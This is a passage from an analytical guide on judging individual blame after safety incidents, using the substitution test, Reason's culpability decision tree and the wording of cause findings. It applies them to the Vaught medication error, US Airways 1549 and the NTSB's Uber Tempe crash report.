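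This decline in attention, known as alert fatigue, could explain why Vaught dismissed the general override messages, which nurses at Vanderbilt may have seen many times a day. It is a weaker explanation for why she did not act on the warning on the vial's cap, because only paralysing drugs carried that warning. It does not explain why she did not read the drug's name, since every vial has one and reading it is part of giving any drug.

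## Judging the operator's conduct with the substitution test

In the substitution test, investigators consider whether a similarly qualified person in the same situation would have acted the same way. If so, punishing the operator is unlikely to prevent a recurrence, because the next person will probably do the same thing. Vaught's colleagues also used overrides, but that doesn't show whether they would have missed the name on the vial.

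The substitution test is a tool for a just culture, a policy that separates honest mistakes from reckless or malicious acts when deciding on sanctions. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) argued that people report their own errors only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. He also thought that workers would not find a blanket amnesty credible. He estimated from experience that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

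### From Johnston to the NHS

Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors, proposed the test in 1995. As Reason quotes it, the assessor imagines someone with comparable qualifications and experience in the operator's place, and asks whether that person would be likely to have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston thought blame would only obscure faults in the system. Reason also proposed asking the operator's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same or a similar mistake.

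These questions set different standards. Suppose one nurse in 100 would pick up the wrong vial and not notice. A nurse who did this would fail the test under Johnston's wording, because a substitute would very probably have behaved differently. She would pass under Reason's wording, because no nurse could be sure of being among the other 99. Assessors should agree on which wording to use before they start.

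British health care has had three guides of this kind. The National Patient Safety Agency's *The Incident Decision Tree* came first, when hospitals commonly suspended the clinicians involved after an incident. NHS Improvement's *A just culture guide* (2018) drew on that tree and on Reason's work. The current guide, NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025), replaced the 2018 guide, according to AHCS's *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents*. Copies of the 2018 guide are still online, so an investigator should check which one a hospital used.

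The substitution test was the fourth question in a copy of the 2018 flowchart released by the Essex health trust EPUT. It is now the first, followed by questions about whether a workable protocol existed, deliberate harm or recklessness, health, and mitigating circumstances. NHS England allows the tool to be used only after a review of the whole system has started and raised concerns about someone's conduct. It also requires a patient safety specialist to work through the questions with a colleague from the workforce team.

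### The questions in Reason's tree

Reason made Johnston's test one step in a decision tree for judging culpability. An assessor takes each unsafe act through the tree separately.

| Step | Question | Where the answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the operator intend both the act and its consequences? | If both, sabotage or similar, probably a matter for the courts |
| Impairment | Had they taken an unauthorised substance? | If so, serious blame, but less if they were treating an illness |
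| Knowing breach | Did they knowingly break a safety procedure, and was it available, workable, intelligible and correct? | A good procedure points to possible recklessness, a bad one to a fault in the system |
| Substitution | Could a well-motivated, equally competent person have made the same error? | If not, check training, selection and experience before considering negligence |
| History | Does the operator have a record of unsafe acts? | The error is blameless either way, but a record suggests retraining or counselling |

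An operator can fail the substitution test without being culpable. Reason gives the example of the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained technician would not have worked as he did, but he had largely taught himself and lacked adequate supervision. Reason's tree therefore attributes the error to the system.

The tree treats a slip more severely if the operator was knowingly breaking a rule at the time, because people should realise that breaking rules makes errors more likely and more harmful.

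### How to run the test

Assessors often run the test in their heads, which makes it easy to imagine an unusually alert substitute, so a trial with real people is better.

1. Choose peers with the same training and comparable experience. Include some from other workplaces, because immediate colleagues may share a local habit.
2. Give them only what the operator had. Use the same displays, documents and competing tasks, and start well before the failure so that they don't know which moment matters.
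3. Hide the outcome from the peers and from whoever assesses their answers.
4. Reproduce the real time pressure, including the time it takes to notice a problem and understand it.
5. Record each person's response before they discuss it. Watch what they do if possible, since people asked what they would have done may give the textbook answer.

Direct evidence supports hiding the outcome from the people judging the conduct. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, average ratings of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The difference was modest, but the outcome also affected the remedies people chose. Among the healthcare staff, 13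 per cent chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm and 25 per cent after a death. Patient safety experts showed less outcome bias overall, but they still showed some.

### US Airways 1549: adding a realistic delay

US Airways Flight 1549 illustrates time pressure well, although the accident was not an automation failure. In January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched the plane in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Investigators wanted to know whether he could have reached a runway.

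That April, the NTSB and other participants in the investigation ran simulations at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The pilots knew the engines would fail and turned towards an airport as soon as they did. They landed in 8 of 15 usable runs: two of six attempts at LaGuardia's runway 22, five of seven at its runway 13 and one of two at Teterboro, New Jersey. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, to allow for recognising the loss of thrust and deciding what to do, and the landing failed.

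A single delayed run is weak evidence, especially because at least one immediate attempt at the same runway also failed. The result is more convincing alongside the recorded flight data, which show that the real aircraft fell from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds. Without thrust, it could not regain that height. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival. Even the 53 per cent figure would have been a poor argument for turning back, because an aircraft that fell short of LaGuardia could have crashed in Manhattan.

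The NTSB also tested the ditching. The target, based on certification criteria, was to meet the water at an angle of 0.5 degrees. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs, the pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and the only one to do better was an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. Sullenberger's angle of 3.4 degrees was much steeper than the target but within the range that other pilots achieved. The NTSB did find that he flew more slowly than he intended, which contributed to the hard impact, and attributed this partly to workload and stress.

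### If seven out of ten peers do the same

Suppose ten peers go through a well-run trial and seven act as the operator did. This is evidence that the conduct was ordinary among peers, so the investigator should look first at the equipment, procedure or training they share. The other three are worth interviewing, because whatever they noticed may suggest a remedy.

The result is still imprecise. If the ten peers are a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all peers who would act this way runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the trial cannot establish that most would. If 70 out of 100 peers did so, the interval would narrow to between 60 and 79 per cent. Neither interval accounts for a biased choice of peers, such as ten friends of the operator from the same ward.

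Small trials are even less useful for rare slips. If one peer in 100 would make the mistake, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the ten will make it, so this result would not prove that the operator was unusually careless. Records of earlier incidents are better evidence in such cases.

### Applying the tree to Vaught and Vasquez

An investigator has to go through the decision tree at least twice for Vaught, once for the override and once for her failure to read the vial, and once for Vasquez, for looking away from the road.

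| Question | Vaught: the override | Vaught: the vial | Vasquez: looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Meant to override, not to harm | Probably a lapse | Meant no harm |
| Impairment | No evidence of it | No evidence of it | Police saw no grounds for testing |
| Knowing breach | Yes, but whether the rule was workable is disputed | The lapse came during an override | Yes, if she was watching the show |
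| Substitution | Colleagues also used overrides | Depends on the wording | Not reached if the breach was knowing |
| History | Not reached | Reached only if she passes the substitution test | Not reached |
| Likely result | System-induced violation | Possible negligence | Possible recklessness |

The more lenient reading seems fairer for the override, because Vaught was used to delays and didn't know the sedative was available under its generic name. A strict assessor could object that its availability made the cabinet's rule workable that day, whether or not she knew.

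Assessors will disagree more about the vial. Other staff had confused the same two drugs, so a competent nurse could have made the mistake, and Vaught may pass under Reason's wording. She probably fails under Johnston's wording, because reading the name is a basic part of giving any drug. She had the training, so the tree then leads to possible negligence. This disagreement resembles the one between ISMP, which would have consoled her about the mix-up, and the nursing consultant who would have fired her. A hospital could narrow the disagreement by asking nurses to prepare a sedative in a simulation, with the same interruptions and the wrong vial in the drawer, and counting how many read the label.

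The judgment of Vasquez depends mainly on which screen she was watching. Uber's ban on phones was clear and easy to follow, so streaming a show while supervising the car suggests recklessness. Staying watchful is hard, which could excuse a wandering mind but not a decision to watch a show. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers said, and Uber expected drivers to do that on the road, the fault would lie more with the company's instructions.

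Before the crash, Uber had dismissed half of the operators it caught breaking its phone ban and retrained the rest. This shows how differently managers can treat similar conduct, though some of the violations may have been worse than others. The record is useful because Herzberg's death could not have influenced those decisions.

### When everyone does it

An operator may pass the substitution test only because peers share the same bad habit. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer holding two vials with identical yellow caps and labels. One contained a paralysing drug and the other the drug that reverses it, and he gave a second dose of the paralysing drug by mistake. The patient came to no harm. When he told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same error but had not spoken out about it.

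The anaesthetist would pass the substitution test easily. That is a good reason not to single him out, but it also means every patient in that hospital faced the same danger. Assessors should treat a pass as a reason to look for the shared cause. According to the trade publication SHP, one energy company replaced its just culture flowchart with questions that cover custom and practice among peers separately from the substitution test. An assessor can then record both that a habit was common locally and that qualified people elsewhere would have avoided it.

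A related objection is that common conduct can still be negligent. Reason explains that the legal standard is what a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided, which may be more than most people in a workplace do. Lord Denning went further in *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), ruling that in highly skilled work with grave risks, a single failure to meet the required standard can justify dismissal. Reason replied that everyone in such a job will eventually fall short, so applying the ruling consistently would mean dismissing them all.

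The objection is correct about the law. Passing the substitution test does not settle whether a patient's family deserves compensation, and a hospital whose nurses all skip a check may be more negligent than one with a single careless nurse. The test is better suited to deciding whether to discipline one person for doing what their colleagues also do.

### How consistently people classify conduct

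Many just culture policies sort conduct into honest error, "at-risk" behaviour and reckless behaviour. People engaged in at-risk behaviour omit a safeguard because they underestimate the danger or have grown used to it, while reckless people consciously disregard the danger. The distinction depends on what the operator was thinking, which assessors usually have to infer after learning how badly things turned out.

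*Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 449 people in Spain, including health workers, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. They watched videos of unsafe care and put each behaviour into one of the three categories. Of their 2,610 usable answers, 48.4 per cent matched the researchers' classification, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless behaviour, at 67.4 per cent, and lowest for at-risk behaviour, at 46 per cent.

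These figures probably understate how well people would agree on typical incidents, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline behaviour. They also set the reference answers themselves, after a pilot with 60 health professionals. None of the videos ended in a death, so knowledge of a fatal outcome cannot explain the disagreement. The participants did not use a decision tree. A tree might make assessors more consistent by having them consider the same points, or they might disagree about whether a procedure was "workable" instead of whether an act was "reckless".

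An employer can reduce the effect of the outcome on its judgment of the operator by asking what it did about the same conduct when nobody was hurt. If managers tolerated a shortcut for years, they will find it hard to justify calling it reckless after a death.

### Who draws the line

Dekker argues that a just culture needs more than a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, because each question in the tree requires another judgement. For example, calling a departure from procedure a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong, although people often have to adapt rules to get the work done. He therefore thinks who draws the line matters more than where it is drawn.

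Vaught's case supports Dekker, since Tennessee's health department first decided not to discipline her and later reversed that decision. But he accepts that people can judge an operator's conduct, and his argument still allows some judgements to be sounder than others. An assessor who has tested ten peers under realistic conditions has better grounds than one who has only read the press coverage.

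Dekker's concern is also practical, because people stop reporting mistakes when they expect unfair treatment. He cites a 50 per cent fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. He considers several alternatives to leaving the decision to ordinary prosecutors, but each has a weakness. A prosecutor based within the industry's regulator would understand the work, but the regulator may have contributed to the accident through poor oversight. A professional board has similar expertise but may sacrifice an individual to protect the profession's reputation.

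An organisation can at least decide before an incident who will judge the operator, and include people who do the same job. Dekker advises that the first person to deal with the operator should not necessarily be their direct manager. NHS England requires two assessors from different teams, but this is only a partial safeguard because both work for the same employer. Someone from outside should join them when management's decisions may have contributed to the harm.

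## Writing the finding of cause

Many readers go straight to the statement of cause, so a badly worded one can mislead them even when the rest of the report is careful. Two investigators who agree on every fact can still give readers different ideas of who was to blame if they word the cause differently.

### How wording assigns blame

ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) shows the effect with two versions of the same finding, about an aircraft landing on a badly drained runway. In the first, the crew mismanaged the airspeed, the airport's managers failed to correct the drainage, and the controllers failed to tell the crew about standing water. In the second, the aircraft crossed the start of the runway 16 knots above its reference speed, the drainage problem was known and uncorrected, and there was a lack of communication between the controllers and the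 crew.

ICAO prefers the second version because it describes functions that fell short instead of groups of people. The wording about airspeed is better, since "16 knots" is a fact that readers can check and "mismanaged" is a judgement. The wording about the controllers is worse, and it shows that neutral wording can shift blame as well as remove it. "Lack of communication" makes the crew seem partly responsible, but they could not have passed on a warning they never received.

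Four features of a finding do most to assign blame:

- The number of causes. If investigators give only one, readers will assume that everything else mattered less.
- The ranking. Readers tend to take a "contributing factor" as background, even when the accident could not have happened without it.
- The phrase "failed to". It describes something that did not happen, and implies that the person had a duty to do it and was able to. Investigators should establish both before using it.
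- The verbs. If the operator "failed" and "ignored" while the company had "inadequate procedures", only the operator seems to have done anything.

### Ranked and unranked causes

US law requires the NTSB to determine probable cause, and the Board usually puts contributing factors in a separate, lower category. ICAO's Annex 13 lets countries report causes, contributing factors or both. ICAO notes that some countries rank them and others list them, usually in the order they occurred. It asks for the deeper, systemic causes as well as the immediate ones. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau lists contributing factors without naming one as the main cause, and separately lists other factors that increased risk.

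The wording of Annex 13 is a compromise. At a 2008 meeting recorded by ICAO (2008), delegates noted that readers could confuse "causes" in a safety report with the legal term used to assign blame and compensation. Some wanted to replace the word, and others wanted to add "contributing factors" beside it. A 2010 amendment introduced the present choice of terms. IFALPA still wants "cause" removed because the word oversimplifies. Removing it would end the ranking of factors, but an unranked list can make a minor factor look as important as a decisive one.

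Members of the NTSB have disagreed about how to rank causes too. After a medical helicopter crashed in Frisco, Colorado, the draft probable cause blamed the pilot. Robert Sumwalt, then a Board member, objected that it "points to the last person who made the last mistake", according to *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The Board's final version instead named the lack of a noticeable alert and a pre-flight check that had drained the hydraulic pressure, and listed the pilot's actions as contributing.

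A ranking of causes also depends on which factors the report lists. In 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The Board named the pilots' failure to notice where they were as the primary cause. Board member Deborah Hersman said the report should have listed nine more contributing factors, including a tired controller, a short-staffed tower and outdated airport charts (Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007)).

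### How often the NTSB names people

In a 2009 review of aviation investigations, Holden found that the NTSB had attributed 26 of 27 accidents (96 per cent) to a human. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, takes this as evidence of a strong bias towards blaming the operator. But a report that named both a pilot and an airline's poor training would also count towards the 26, so the figure does not show that the Board blamed only the pilots.

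In an earlier study, *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson examined all 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004, covering aviation, rail, road, marine, pipeline and hazardous materials accidents. They separately classified every probable cause and contributing factor. Depending on the researcher, 15 or 16 reports cited individuals but no organisation, and 33 or 40 cited organisations but no individual. On this evidence, the NTSB's major investigations did not usually attribute accidents to operators alone.

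Aviation was the exception. Of the 30 aviation reports, each researcher found that nine cited only individuals and seven or eight cited only organisations. They found that 70 to 73 per cent cited individuals at all, well below Holden's 96 per cent. The two studies probably covered different accidents or differed in whom they counted.

Holloway and Johnson's main totals combine probable causes with contributing factors, so they cannot show whether the Board ranked people above equipment, but their detailed figures for 21 road accidents separate the two. Each researcher found 29 citations of human error, of which 20 or 21 were in the probable cause. They found 12 or 19 citations of design, depending on the researcher, and only one or four of these were in the probable cause. Some of that gap is reasonable, because in the two accidents they quote, the design faults were missing seat belts on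 a coach and poorly padded school bus interiors, which worsened the injuries but did not cause the crashes.

In a more recent count, Aerossurance scored the Board's full aviation accident reports from 2016 to May 2021 at 8.5 out of 17 for probable causes that blamed the crew. The score would have been 9.5, or 56 per cent, but Aerossurance subtracted a point for a report that praised a crew. This is one consultancy's informal judgement, but it suggests that the Board still names the crew in about half of these statements.

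### The Tempe statement

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's "failure" to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

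Of the report's 19 findings, however, 11 concern Uber's technology or management, three concern government regulation, and only two concern the operator's conduct that night. In one of those two, the Board calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". In another finding, it states that Uber's safety culture contributed specifically to that distraction. By the Board's own account, then, one of the contributing factors helped produce the probable cause.

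The investigators also described the operator's conduct as a "failure", while they described the software as having "functional limitations" and an "inability" to classify the pedestrian. The findings include two deliberate choices by Uber, to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking and to remove the second operator. Neither appears in the statement of cause, which refers only to "procedures", "oversight" and "mechanisms". Saying that the operator failed to watch because she was distracted also explains little, since it describes the same lapse twice.

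Marc Green, a human factors expert, agrees with almost all of the Board's analysis but calls its conclusion astonishing. He suggests that the Board treated the event closest to the crash as the probable cause. If so, he argues, it applied that rule inconsistently, because the pedestrian's crossing and the software's errors were just as close. He also thinks the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind when Uber had created the conditions for it. He warns that most readers will simply conclude that Vasquez was to blame.

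Green's point about consistency is his best, because the report never explains how the Board ranked the causes. Other parts of his case are weaker. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome, because very few people supervising such a car would have reacted in time. That contradicts the Board's calculation that a driver had at least 1.9 seconds to start braking. Green also quotes "Why would someone do this?" and the answer "Automation complacency!" as the Board's words, but they come from a separate statement by its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, who used the same phrase about Uber's decision to drop the second operator.

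The best defence of the Board's wording is that the operator's inattention was what made that night unusual. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software's limitations were there before the crash, whereas an attentive operator would probably have prevented it or made it less severe. The Board also described the operator's longest look away from the road as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which is more than a wandering mind. ICAO tells investigators not to leave out a cause merely because readers might infer blame from it. Naming the operator also did not narrow the remedies, since all six recommendations went to organisations.

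This defence justifies listing the operator's distraction as a cause, but not ranking it above the others. Nobody knows how many other operators looked away on those 50,000 trips, so her distraction may not have been what made that night unusual. The ranking would be easier to defend if the Board had stated its rule and applied it to the software too.

### Two other ways to write it

The first alternative follows the Australian format and uses only what the NTSB found.

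Factors that contributed to the crash:

- Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of automated vehicles.
- Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its software's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.
- Uber did not adequately recognise the risk of automation complacency or develop effective countermeasures, and it rarely monitored its operators.
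- The pedestrian crossed in front of the car at night, away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her perception and judgement.
- The operator was visually distracted for a prolonged period and did not detect the pedestrian in time. An attentive operator would likely have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Other factors that increased risk:

- Uber's software did not brake in an emergency if a crash was unavoidable.
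- Uber switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.
- Uber removed the second operator, which increased the demands on the one who remained.

The second alternative explains how the main factors combined:

> The car hit the pedestrian because neither its software nor its operator responded to her in time. The software could not classify her correctly or predict her path. The operator was visually distracted, a typical effect of automation complacency. An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had not developed effective measures against complacency, rarely monitored its operators and had removed the second operator from its cars.

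Neither version mentions a phone, because none of the 19 findings mentions one. The Board mentions the phone in its analysis and its statement of cause.

| Version | What a prosecutor might do | What a designer might do |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB's statement | Build a case on the operator's phone use and treat Uber's conduct as mitigation | Add a camera to watch the operator, and give the software less attention |
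| Unranked list | Check whether each party broke a legal duty, the operator included | Work through all the faults, perhaps starting with the cheapest |
| Explanation | Ask why Uber relied on one unmonitored person, but still see that she could probably have prevented the crash | Make sure that the software and the operator are unlikely to fail at the same moment |

These predictions are untested. A prosecutor still has to prove an offence with evidence, so the wording is more likely to affect whom they investigate than whom they can convict. Congress has barred the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, but journalists and employers can still repeat the probable cause. Uber's engineers hardly needed the statement, because the company had changed its software, braking and supervision before the Board published it. The wording matters more to other developers who read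 only the summary.

The explanation is the most useful of the three because it shows why one person's distraction was enough to kill someone. It is also the easiest to get wrong, since every causal claim in it needs evidence.

### A checklist for the reviewer

Someone reviewing a draft finding should ask:

1. Does every action or omission by the operator have an explanation? "Failed to monitor" is only a description.
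2. Does each explanation have evidence from this case? General research, which the NTSB mostly relied on for complacency in Tempe, shows only that an explanation is plausible.
3. Is the finding as certain as the analysis, and no more? ICAO requires a cause that was "likely" in the analysis to stay "likely" in the conclusion. If the evidence is insufficient, investigators should say that the cause is undetermined.
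4. If the draft ranks the causes, does it state the rule? Apply the same rule to the machine, the company and any bystander.
5. Would the verbs survive a swap? If the operator "failed" to see a pedestrian, ask whether the software "failed" to recognise her too.
6. Has anything important dropped out between the findings and the cause? In the Tempe report, the removal of the second operator did.
7. Do the recommendations reach people who can change the system? ICAO wants each one sent to a specific body, which then has 90 days to say what it will do. A recommendation that operators should pay more attention has no such recipient.
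8. Is the operator's own contribution there? Ethiopia's report on Flight 302 left it out of the causes, as the NTSB objected. British health inquiries tend the same way. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors*, an analysis of their reports, found that most emphasised the organisation even when the inquiry was about one person's wrongdoing. In one exception, the patients' own lawyer insisted that the failures were mainly of "personality", not of the system.
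9. Who disagreed, and can readers see why? Under ICAO's rules, a country that took part in the investigation can have its unresolved technical objections attached to the final report. Read those and any statements by individual board members before accepting the summary.
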